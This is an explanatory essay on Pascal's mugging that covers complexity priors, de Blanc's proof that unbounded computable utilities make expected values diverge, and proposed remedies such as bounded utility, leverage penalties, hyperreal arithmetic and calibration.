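# Tiny Probabilities of Enormous Stakes: Calibration, Priors and Trust in Expected Values

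## The mugger's offer and the reasoning for paying

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward for paying, or threatens an enormous harm for refusing. He is almost certainly lying. But the usual way to value an uncertain outcome is to multiply its value by its probability, and by that calculation even a tiny chance of something enormous can be worth more than the small sum, so the victim should pay. Few people who hear the story agree. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that belief in God is a prudent bet because the possible reward is infinite.

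The mugger only illustrates a general problem. The same multiplication of probability by value comes up whenever an act has a very small chance of a very large effect, and it is hard to say which of the resulting expected values to trust.

*Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) sets out Bayesian decision theory, in which a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who thinks heads as likely as tails gives heads a probability of 0.5. A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. Suppose a bag holds 1,024 coins, one of them with two heads, and you draw a coin without looking. Your prior that you hold the two-headed coin is 1 in 1,024, or odds of 1 to 1,023. If you toss the coin and it lands heads, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1, because heads is twice as probable with the two-headed coin as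 with an ordinary one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit, and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n. Ten heads in a row are ten bits, which multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring them to about even.

The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. A ticket that has a 1 in 20 chance of paying 100 dollars, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 5 dollars.

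The last term is the complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than its rival starts out 1,048,576 times less probable. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) points out that this is less harsh than it sounds, because anyone who tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the sequence comes to believe something they would have given odds of a million to one against. Solomonoff induction is the standard formal version of the complexity prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that it combines two old maxims, which are to favour simple explanations over complex ones and never to discard an explanation that remains possible. It measures a hypothesis by the length of the computer program that generates its predictions, regardless of how long the program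 would run or how large a universe it would describe.

### Two versions of the case

Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had pointed out a problem with that last feature six years earlier. His blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which named the problem, describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix, the computer simulation we supposedly live in, to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

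The four arrows in the mugger's number are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation: 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so three arrows already give a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is far more complex than it sounds in English. Our world would have to be a computation, run inside an environment able to simulate arbitrarily many people, and the mugger would have to be in touch with an operator outside it. Specifying all of that takes many bits, and each bit halves the probability. The number of victims adds almost no bits, however, because a short program computes it. Even a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has letters (a few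 million), then a 1, would barely reduce the expected number of victims. Multiplying 3↑↑4 by that probability would remove only a few million of its roughly 3.6 trillion digits, and 3↑↑4 is minute beside the mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by the same probability leaves, as Yudkowsky says, pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

He did not recommend paying. He wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but that he could not satisfactorily explain why. People dismiss the mugger, but he worried about an artificial intelligence built to calculate its probabilities by some approximation of Solomonoff induction, which would act on whatever answer it calculated.

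In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the case into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he bargains for the wallet. He offers to come back the next day with double its contents, then with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that he would keep his promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the man much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

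That is a good answer, but the mugger gets round it by changing the question. He now claims magic powers from the Seventh Dimension, and asks how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. After Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which they agree to call 1 Util, so 10 quadrillion days would have made the deal exactly even. The promise is therefore worth 100 Utils in expectation, or nearly 100 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal has already said that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he believes in neither risk aversion nor discounting the future. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

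*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to quote odds until he hears the reward. He compares the mugger's method to a game of naming the higher number, which the person who goes second can always win. Instead of a figure, he gives a formula in which the chance of receiving x days is 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> × (x + 1,000), so no single promise, however large, has an expected value of even a millionth of a day. The mugger then produces a Boss with exponentially many helpers, all silently making the same promise, and the formula no longer justifies keeping the wallet. Pascal replaces it with one in which the probability falls exponentially, but admits, when asked, that his only reason for the change is that he wants to keep his money.

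Yudkowsky's version does not depend on the order of the questions. A reasoner with a complexity prior has in effect set his odds before the mugger speaks, because the prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses according to their complexity.

Both versions involve finite amounts, unlike Pascal's original wager. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* explains that an infinite prize gives a lottery ticket infinite expected value, however long the odds. That makes the wager powerful but also rather easy to resist, because there are many possible gods and some of them would undermine the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Yudkowsky remarks that since every prize is infinite, one can easily argue that the prizes cancel. Bostrom's Pascal has doubts about infinite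 values, and the mugger assures him that the offer involves none.

The contrast between infinite and finite payoffs depends on the arithmetic used for infinities. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) values an eternity in heaven at kω, where ω is an infinite number that obeys much of ordinary arithmetic. A probability p of heaven is then worth pkω, so a god who is twice as probable is worth twice as much, and rival gods no longer automatically cancel out. Finite payoffs already work this way, since every difference in probability changes the expected value in proportion to what is at stake.

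Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's payoff is too small. A thousand quadrillion is 10<sup>18</sup>, and he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> to the hypothesis that a random person runs the world as a simulation. A complexity prior can easily go that low, since 60 bits of description cut a probability by a factor of 10<sup>18</sup>. Even a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) lives takes only about 332 bits to offset, and a full specification of the mugger's home universe and state of mind could plausibly be that long. Offsetting a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) would take on the order of a googol bits, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody can seriously maintain that the mugger's story is that complicated. The complexity penalty is a single exponential, so a payoff has to be at least doubly exponential to exceed it.

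This is right about the complexity prior, but Bostrom's dialogue does not mention one. His Pascal makes up a probability, and 10<sup>18</sup> days are more than enough to outweigh it. The mugger could also persuade a better-prepared victim, because he says he can grant any finite amount of Utility and so could promise a googolplex of days.

### The argument in five premises

With the numbers large enough, the reasoning for paying comes down to this:

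1. Value grows without limit as the number of lives (or happy days) grows.
2. Every coherent hypothesis has some probability above zero.
3. The prior probability of a hypothesis falls only with its complexity, whatever the size of the stakes it describes.
4. The best act is the one with the highest expected value.
5. The possibilities in which paying does enormous good and those in which it does enormous harm do not cancel exactly.

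Let N be the number of lives at stake and c the cost of paying, measured in the same units. Let p be the probability that paying saves the N lives, and q the probability that paying dooms them, for example because the mugger spares people only when his victim refuses. Then the expected gain from paying is (p − q) × N − c. The first three premises allow the mugger to make N as large as he likes while p and q stay roughly the same. If p exceeds q by any amount that a reasonable calculation could produce, some value of N with a short description is large enough to make the gain positive. By the fourth premise, the victim should then pay.

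Because the conclusion is so hard to accept, most of the literature is about which premise to reject. Those who favour bounded utility reject the first and limit how much value any outcome can have. Others reject the second and give some coherent hypotheses zero probability. The third premise has attracted the most inventive responses. One proposal penalises hypotheses for the computing time or memory they would require. Another, the leverage penalty, lowers the prior in proportion to the number of people a hypothesis says you can affect. Treating an enormous estimate as a noisy measurement and shrinking it towards the prior average also rejects the third premise, because it presupposes a prior on which enormous effects are rare for some reason besides their complexity. Others keep the probabilities unchanged but reject the rule of maximising expected value, either by ignoring sufficiently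 small probabilities or by weighing risk in some other way.

The first three premises cause problems even without a mugger. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that under a somewhat stricter version of them, expected utility gives no way to choose between policies. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest fix. He also considers a smaller set of hypotheses, and an uncomputable utility function, which could be unbounded but still grow slowly enough to keep expected values finite.

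### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

Most people first try rejecting the fifth premise. The mugger might do the reverse of what he says, killing everyone if he gets the money and sparing them if he doesn't, and nobody in the alley can rule this out. If the two possibilities are equally likely, then p equals q, the huge terms cancel, and only the loss of five dollars remains.

Tom McCabe, one of the first to comment on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause near-infinite suffering if some eccentric programmer of our simulation had set it up that way. Nobody refrains from typing them, because nothing makes that outcome more likely than the opposite one, and McCabe asked why the mugger's threat should be treated differently. Another commenter answered that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would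 predict. The threat is very weak evidence, but it still makes the threatened harm more likely than the opposite outcome.

Yudkowsky's reply goes further, since it also applies to the keyboard. "Typing this saves everyone" and "typing this kills everyone" are different hypotheses, and a reasoner who computed their probabilities without wanting them to match would have no reason to expect them to be exactly equal. Even if they differed by only 2 to the minus googolplex, the difference in expected utility would be that number times 3↑↑↑↑3, which is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

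The larger the offer, the more closely p and q must match. In Bostrom's dialogue p is 10<sup>−16</sup>, N is 10<sup>18</sup> and the wallet is worth 1 Util, so Pascal may keep his wallet if q is within one per cent of p. A rough sense that the mugger is as likely to do one thing as the other might well be accurate to one per cent. But if the mugger offers a googolplex of days, the two probabilities have to agree to about a googol decimal places, and no judgement about anybody's character is that precise.

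The five premises as they stand establish that the remote possibilities decide the matter, but not that the victim should pay. Another of Yudkowsky's early critics, addressed in the thread as Andrew, said he had never claimed that two huge numbers would cancel exactly. He objected that Yudkowsky assumed the difference between them favoured paying. Yudkowsky answered that the problem is the same if the difference is negative. I take this as half a concession, because if q is greater than p, the reasoner should refuse the mugger, even if refusing means losing everything he owns. The argument for paying needs the further premise that the mugger's word, on balance, counts in his favour.

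Hiller and Hasan give the most careful defence of cancellation, the view that the possible rewards for paying and for refusing offset each other. In their story, a Mysterious Stranger asks Pascal to consider the other figures in the alley. One of them might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he turned the mugger down. Pascal can't call this impossible, because he didn't call the mugger's story impossible either. On this view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possible reward for paying, so that Pascal overlooks the possible rewards for refusing. Once Pascal notices that each outlandish reward for paying is matched by an equally probable and equally large reward for refusing, he may disregard both.

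They don't take this as a reason to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel out and the risk counts. The chance that the mugger will knock Pascal down within a particular quadrillionth of a second also counts. Each such chance is tiny, but stepping back lowers all of them, so Pascal steps back.

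Hiller and Hasan also argue that the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's confidence in him at all. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, whereas a man without powers might well want one, so the request is better evidence of a fraud than of a wizard. This seems correct, and it could be enough against Bostrom's numbers. If wizards are a hundred times less likely than frauds to ask for wallets, the request divides the odds by a further hundred, which is enough to eliminate Pascal's surplus. (He quoted his odds after hearing most of the patter, though, so he may already have allowed for this.) The argument does not help against a googolplex. It lowers both p and q by lowering the probability that the mugger has the powers, but cancellation requires p and q to be equal. They are not equal if a wizard who asks for wallets is even slightly more likely to reward those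 who hand them over than those who don't, or the reverse.

The defence therefore works only if the remote possibilities on the two sides match exactly. Hiller and Hasan allow that some of them may be objectively more likely than others, but reply that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to assign either side the greater expected value. That may be true of someone whose beliefs about wizards are as coarse as most people's. A reasoner with a complexity prior cannot give this reply, because his probabilities come from the lengths of programs. If the shortest program for a world that rewards refusal is one bit longer than the shortest program for a world that rewards payment, the first world starts out half as probable as the second. Claiming that the two sides match exactly means denying that probability always follows complexity, which gives up the third premise as well as the fifth.

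Another argument for refusing is that paying could also lead to enormous losses. A victim who pays the first mugger has less left for the next one, who might be genuine, and a reputation for paying will attract many frauds. Unlike the loss of a wallet, these losses can be as large as the one the mugger threatens. But someone who keeps his five dollars for this reason is saving them for a more credible mugger. He is still steering his life around Pascal's mugging, which, as one commenter observed, is hardly a way of disagreeing with it.

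## Why a preference for simple hypotheses makes expected values diverge

A reasoner with a complexity prior can have trouble comparing actions even if he never meets a mugger. He already gives some probability to every coherent story in which an enormous number of lives depends on whether he takes the bus. There are infinitely many such stories, and the expected value of taking the bus is a sum over all of them. This sum converges if its running totals approach a finite number. Otherwise it diverges, and taking the bus has no finite expected value to compare with that of walking.

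Predictions do not have this problem. To forecast rain, the reasoner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of rain if that hypothesis is true, then adds up the products. The probability of rain is at most 1 under any hypothesis, so each product is at most the probability of the hypothesis, and the sum is at most 1. Very improbable hypotheses also have little effect on the forecast. If the nth hypothesis has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, all the hypotheses after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million, so leaving them out changes the forecast by at most that much.

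With enough evidence, predictions from a universal prior also converge to those of the true environment. Marcus Hutter relies on this fact in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced the idealised agent now known as AIXI. He is more cautious about the agent's actions, which he thinks could converge to the best possible ones "at least for bounded horizon", meaning when the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

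That caution makes sense because payoffs, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Suppose again that the nth hypothesis has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, and that its payoff is a tower of n twos, so the third pays 2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup> = 16. The expected value then diverges, whereas it would converge if the payoff were 1.5<sup>n</sup>.

| n | Probability | Tower of n twos | Probability × tower | 1.5<sup>n</sup> | Probability × 1.5<sup>n</sup> |
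|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 16 | 2 | 3.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 5.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 2<sup>65,531</sup> | 7.59 | 0.24 |

With the towers, the running totals are 1, 2, 4, 4,100 and then a number of almost 20,000 digits. From the fourth hypothesis on, nearly all of each total comes from its last term. With payoffs of 1.5<sup>n</sup>, each product is three quarters of the one before, and the sum is exactly 3. These payoffs have no upper limit either (the hundredth is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>), so unlimited payoffs alone do not make an expected value diverge. Whether it diverges depends on how fast the payoffs grow compared with how fast the probabilities shrink. With payoffs of 2<sup>n</sup>, every product is 1 and the sum grows without limit. This is the St Petersburg gamble,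 which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738.

Under a real complexity prior, the expected value diverges even for the second column of payoffs. The table halves the probability each time n goes up by one, as if describing the number n took n bits, but it takes far fewer. The number one million, for example, fits into 20 bits. A hypothesis with a payoff of 1.5 to the power of one million is therefore less probable by a factor of about a million for the size of the payoff, and by a fixed factor for the rest of its description. The payoff has more than 176,000 digits, so it easily outweighs both reductions.

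### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky mentions in *Pascal's Mugging* that he discussed a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006 with three people, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc. De Blanc (2007) proved that the problem is general in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*.

His model of the world is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers, where the input stands for an act and the output for what happens. The agent has tried a finite number of acts and knows their results. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with those results. A function is computable if some program halts with the right output for every input. To find the expected utility of an untried act k, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis f by the utility of the outcome f(k), then adds up the products.

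The theorem needs two conditions. First, some program must be able to calculate, from the text of any hypothesis, a positive lower bound on that hypothesis's probability. A complexity prior meets this condition because a program can calculate the bound by counting the bits in the text. The probabilities themselves need not be computable. Second, some program must be able to calculate a lower bound on the absolute value of each outcome's utility, and these bounds must rise without limit. Anyone who assigns a utility of n to n lives meets this condition.

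The proof starts with a function B that grows extraordinarily fast. If all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, B(x) is the largest number that any program numbered x or lower outputs on input k, ignoring programs that never halt. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which similarly measure how much a program of limited size can do before it halts.

B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give another computable function, F, that was larger than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, number p, outputs F(p). But B(p) is by definition at least as large as anything program p outputs, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F is larger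 everywhere.

Any program that outputs a large number when given k can be turned into a hypothesis about the world. Under this hypothesis, acts already tried have their known results, and any other act leads to the first outcome whose utility is certain to be at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. One can find that outcome by running the program and then searching through the outcomes in order. The search must succeed because the lower bounds on the size of the utilities rise without limit. The hypothesis is peculiar, but it is computable and fits all the evidence, so the agent has to give it some probability. If the program is the one with the largest output among programs 0 to j, the absolute value of the utility is at least B(j).

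An algorithm can translate each program into its corresponding hypothesis, and the lower bound on that hypothesis's probability is computable. There is therefore a computable function q such that the hypothesis built from the record-holding program up to number j has a probability of at least 1/q(j). Since B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, the hypothesis has a utility of size at least q(j) and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so their product is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

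With a bounded utility function, the sum always converges because it can never exceed the highest possible utility. De Blanc therefore concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

A comment on Paul Christiano's blog post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) sketches a shorter route to much the same result. A universal prior includes hypotheses that involve chance, such as the hypothesis that a St Petersburg gamble determines the outcome. The commenter constructs this hypothesis by drawing a target utility at random, with the gamble's odds, and then searching through the outcomes until one reaches the target. This procedure is computable, so the prior gives it some positive weight. The gamble's expected value is infinite, and it stays infinite even when multiplied by a weight of 2<sup>−300</sup>.

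Penalising complexity more harshly does not solve the problem, because the theorem allows the lower bound on the probabilities to be any computable function, however fast it falls. A prior that gave the nth hypothesis a probability of 1 divided by a tower of n twos would offset the towers in the table, but other hypotheses have payoffs that grow faster still, and B outgrows any penalty computed from the text of the hypothesis alone. A prior escapes the theorem only if its lower bound is not computable. This happens when the probability falls with the stakes, as under a leverage penalty, because calculating the stakes means running the hypothesis, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether it will halt.

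### An attempted counterexample

A contributor to the web forum LessWrong found the proof too hard to follow and tried to refute the theorem with an example. In his example the utility of an outcome n is n, so utility is computable and unbounded. The ith possible world on a list has probability 3/4<sup>i</sup>, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and it never yields utility above 2<sup>i</sup>. The ith term of the expected utility is then at most 3 × 2<sup>i</sup>/4<sup>i</sup>, or 3/2<sup>i</sup>, so the sum is at most 3.

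The arithmetic is correct, but the list leaves out most of the hypotheses. The theorem requires the set to include every computable function that fits the evidence. For several rounds, the author argued that a counterexample may use any possible case. He conceded after considering a function that agrees with the fourth world on his list for every act the agent has tried, but behaves quite differently for all other acts. The evidence cannot distinguish the two, so any set of hypotheses that contains one must contain the other, and his set did not.

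He noticed that saving his example would require the agent to give zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has strictly ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. Most people do treat such hypotheses as if they had no probability. But a reasoner who does this on principle can never learn that one of them is true. Doing so also means giving up the second premise of the argument for paying the mugger, that every coherent hypothesis has a probability above zero.

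### Agents that keep acting

In the 2007 model the agent evaluates a single act, but in de Blanc's 2009 paper it can act forever. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives a perception, which may depend on everything it has done so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history, and utility is a function of the entire infinite sequence of perceptions.

No program can read an infinite sequence, so the condition on utility is slightly different. A program must be able to establish, from some finite beginnings of sequences, a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and these minimums must have no upper limit. If utility is unbounded above in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

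The environments behind this result first repeat everything the agent has already perceived, then supply a sequence with an enormous guaranteed utility regardless of its actions. Each predicts the agent's past perceptions with certainty, so by Bayes' rule those perceptions cannot lower its probability. New perceptions will rule out many of these environments, but others will fit, so more experience never solves the problem.

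The divergence remains when the agent compares two policies, even though an environment that ignores the agent's actions gives every policy the same payoff and so adds nothing to the difference. A hypothesis can instead give the enormous payoff to those who take the bus and a familiar, dull result to those who walk. This change adds only a fixed number of bits, so the difference in expected value between taking the bus and walking also has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more. Swapping the bus and the walk produces infinitely many such terms in the opposite direction, and there is no more reason to expect the two sets to cancel here than there was in the alley example.

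De Blanc doubts one of his assumptions, that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care only about their perceptions of their friends and family, and not about the friends and family themselves. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover Pascal's mugging, because the mugger threatens to kill people in a simulation that the person being mugged would never see.

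This gap probably makes little difference. The proof requires a mechanical way to write, for any number M, a hypothesis that fits the evidence and makes utility at least M in size. Someone who measures utility by counting lives can take a description of his own surroundings and add a program for a distant world with M happy people. The proof then works as before, if a program can specify a happy life. De Blanc says only that it may be possible to extend the result to other kinds of utility function.

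His example of an unbounded utility function that escapes the theorem is also rather remote from what people care about, because it measures value by how hard something is to describe, and nobody values lives that way. It sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. With his illustrative prior, which gives the ith program a weight of about 2<sup>−i</sup>, the sum converges because the ith program is only about log<sub>2</sub> i bits long.

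### Whether divergence is fatal

One reaction is that infinite sums have little to do with practical decisions. A comment on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests that there may be only finitely many possible outcomes, because a limited region of space and time can hold only a limited amount of information. If so, every expected value is finite.

A limit would make the expected value finite, but the result would depend almost entirely on where the limit lies. If the tower example stops after four hypotheses, the total is 4,100. If it stops after five, the total has nearly 20,000 digits. The reasoner would also have to be certain that the limit exists, because the divergent part still diverges when multiplied by any nonzero probability that it doesn't. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* gives an example without exotic programs. If a civilisation runs the same risk r of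 ending each year, it can expect to last about 1/r years. If r could be anything between zero and some upper limit, with all values equally likely, the average of 1/r is infinite, even though the civilisation is certain to end.

*impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that the problem arises even for someone who never calculates an expected value. Suppose you have a lottery with a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/8 chance of saving 3, a 1/16 chance of saving 9, and so on, with the prize tripling each time. You then exchange every prize for an even chance between nothing and the next prize up, so saving nobody becomes an even chance of saving 1 life, and saving 1 life becomes an even chance of saving 3. If you value lives without limit and in proportion to their number, every exchange is an improvement.

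After all the exchanges, the chance of saving nobody is half of the total probability, or 1/2. The chance of saving 1 life is half of the old chance of saving nobody, or 1/4, and the chance of saving 3 is half of the old chance of saving 1, or 1/8. This is the lottery you started with. You improved every part of it, so by your own standards it is better than itself.

The argument assumes dominance, the principle that replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better. Christiano thinks that rejecting unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way to avoid the conclusion, though he admits that people cannot simply choose what they care about. Another way is to treat any two infinitely good prospects as incomparable. But if every act has an infinite expected value, someone who does this cannot even prefer having an extra dollar in every possible world.

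Several commenters reject a different assumption, that one must have preferences over every lottery that can be described. They point out that unbounded utilities cause no contradiction as long as extremely good and extremely bad events are unlikely enough for the expected values to converge, as they do for the payoffs of 1.5<sup>n</sup> in the table. This is a good answer for people whose beliefs have that property, but the theorem shows that a reasoner with a complexity prior and a computable utility function cannot have such beliefs. He would have to think large stakes improbable because they are large. Divergence therefore shows that the first three premises cannot all be combined with the rule of maximising expected value, but it does not show which of these to give up.

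### Giving infinite expectations a size

*Evaluating the Infinite* keeps unbounded utility and changes the arithmetic. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which include ω, the infinite number that appeared earlier in the value of an eternity in heaven. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal number, and the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on represents ω. Ord identifies an infinite sum with the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sum is ω. In the same way, 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, whereas in the ordinary theory both sums are simply infinite.

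Ord evaluates a gamble by going through the possible levels of utility in order, multiplying each by its probability and adding the results. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each of these levels contributes 1. The running totals are therefore 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on, and the nth is log<sub>2</sub> n rounded down. The gamble is worth log<sub>2</sub> ω rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. A 50 per cent chance of the gamble is worth half as much. Raising one of the gamble's prizes by 7 units adds 7 times that prize's probability. Gambles with infinite expectations can therefore differ in value, so it again makes sense to prefer one to another.

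The order of summation affects the answer. Adding up the same gamble toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. The chosen order also produces small errors. If every prize doubles, the value should double, but the running totals are 2 less than double. Ord suggests adding up the outcomes from worst to best by their share of the probability, which might fix this, but he has not worked out the details.

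Sums whose terms change sign are a more serious difficulty. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and an ultrafilter determines which sets are large. The sum is a positive infinite number if the odd positions form a large set and a negative infinite number if the even positions do. There are many ultrafilters, none of them can be specified in full, and there is no reason to prefer one over another. Ord therefore treats a comparison as settled only if it comes out the same on every ultrafilter.

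An agent whose utility is unbounded in both directions may be unable to settle most comparisons between acts. Under a complexity prior, the hypotheses that favour paying the mugger and those that favour refusing are in no particular order when ranked by their stakes. As the calculation includes higher stakes, the act with the larger total may keep changing, and then neither act is definitely better.

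The new arithmetic doesn't preserve dominance either. Ord's method gives the lottery with prizes of 1, 3 and 9 lives a single value, so the lottery is not better than itself, but improving every part of it no longer improves the whole. Ord discusses a related problem with the St Petersburg gamble. The gamble is worth an infinite amount, so a person should be willing to give up something of that value for a ticket. Yet the ticket is certain to pay only a finite prize, so he is certain to regret the exchange. Any finite price would be too low, because the gamble would have a higher expected value even if it were stopped after some finite number of tosses. Ord's best guess is that we must give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

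He does not claim to have solved the problem of tiny probabilities. On his theory, any ordinary chance of a prize worth ω, however small, is better than both the St Petersburg gamble and any finite good. He calls this a challenge, but doubts that the answer involves infinity, since Bostrom's mugger causes similar trouble with finite amounts. He looks for an answer in limits on what morality can demand. It might be permissible to decline the gamble even if taking it is better. The mugger's victim could then permissibly keep his wallet, although handing it over would still be the better act.

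Ord developed the theory mainly because the usual remedy, bounded utility, changes how we should value finite things to avoid a difficulty with infinite ones. He thinks this is rash while mathematics may offer another solution. His theory weakens the argument that utility must be bounded because infinite expectations cannot be compared. It is less helpful to a reasoner with a complexity prior, because it may leave the comparison they need unsettled.

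### Utility for universal agents

AIXI, the agent for which Hutter's predictions were meant, does not have de Blanc's problem, because its utility is bounded. It has a complexity prior, but it maximises a sum of rewards from a finite set, and later rewards count for less, so that the total can never exceed a fixed amount.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace rewards with the agent's preferences over whole histories of actions and perceptions. They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Without this requirement there may be no best policy. They give the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t. The agent should press the button eventually, but at every moment it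 does better to wait one step longer.

Continuity also rules out unbounded utility in Wyeth and Hutter's setting, because each step has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions. If utility were unbounded, some first step would leave it unbounded, then some second step, and so on forever. Every finite beginning of the resulting history would leave utility unbounded, but continuity requires a long enough beginning to confine it to a bounded range. This argument does not apply to de Blanc's model, where a perception can be any natural number, so each step may have infinitely many possibilities. Wyeth and Hutter's agent can have a much wider range of goals than AIXI, but its utility cannot grow without limit as the number of lives increases.

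Most of their paper is about a different gap in the theory. Some programs in the universal prior predict the beginning of a history and then stop producing output. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this and suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of filling it in and evaluates each policy by the worst of them.

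Whether the end of the predictions is taken to mean death or ignorance can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives a reward of 2, but each use of the risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, always choosing the risky action is worth 4/3 even under the worst continuation, which still gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step because the example contains no smaller reward.

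The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does. A technical advantage of treating the gaps as ignorance is that a program can approximate the agent's expected utility from below under fairly general conditions. Wyeth and Hutter do not think that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

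This kind of pessimism would not protect the agent from a mugger anyway, because it applies only where a hypothesis stops making predictions. A hypothesis can predict every step of a history in which the agent pays five dollars and 3↑↑↑↑3 people go on to live happily, which leaves no missing probability to reassign. The agent gives this hypothesis its full prior probability, and only the upper limit on utility keeps its contribution to expected utility small.

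## What it takes for a very small probability to be well calibrated

Bostrom's Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, which gives an offer of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days an expected value of 100 happy days. The expected value would have been a billion days if he had said one in a billion, and a trillionth of a day if he had said one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Pascal made his figure up, and it is hard to say what would have made it right.

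The usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if a share p of the claims he gives probability p turn out true. If he gives rain a 30 per cent chance on 100 different days, it should rain on about 30 of them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which compares language models with human forecasters, distinguishes calibration from resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts have no resolution and don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

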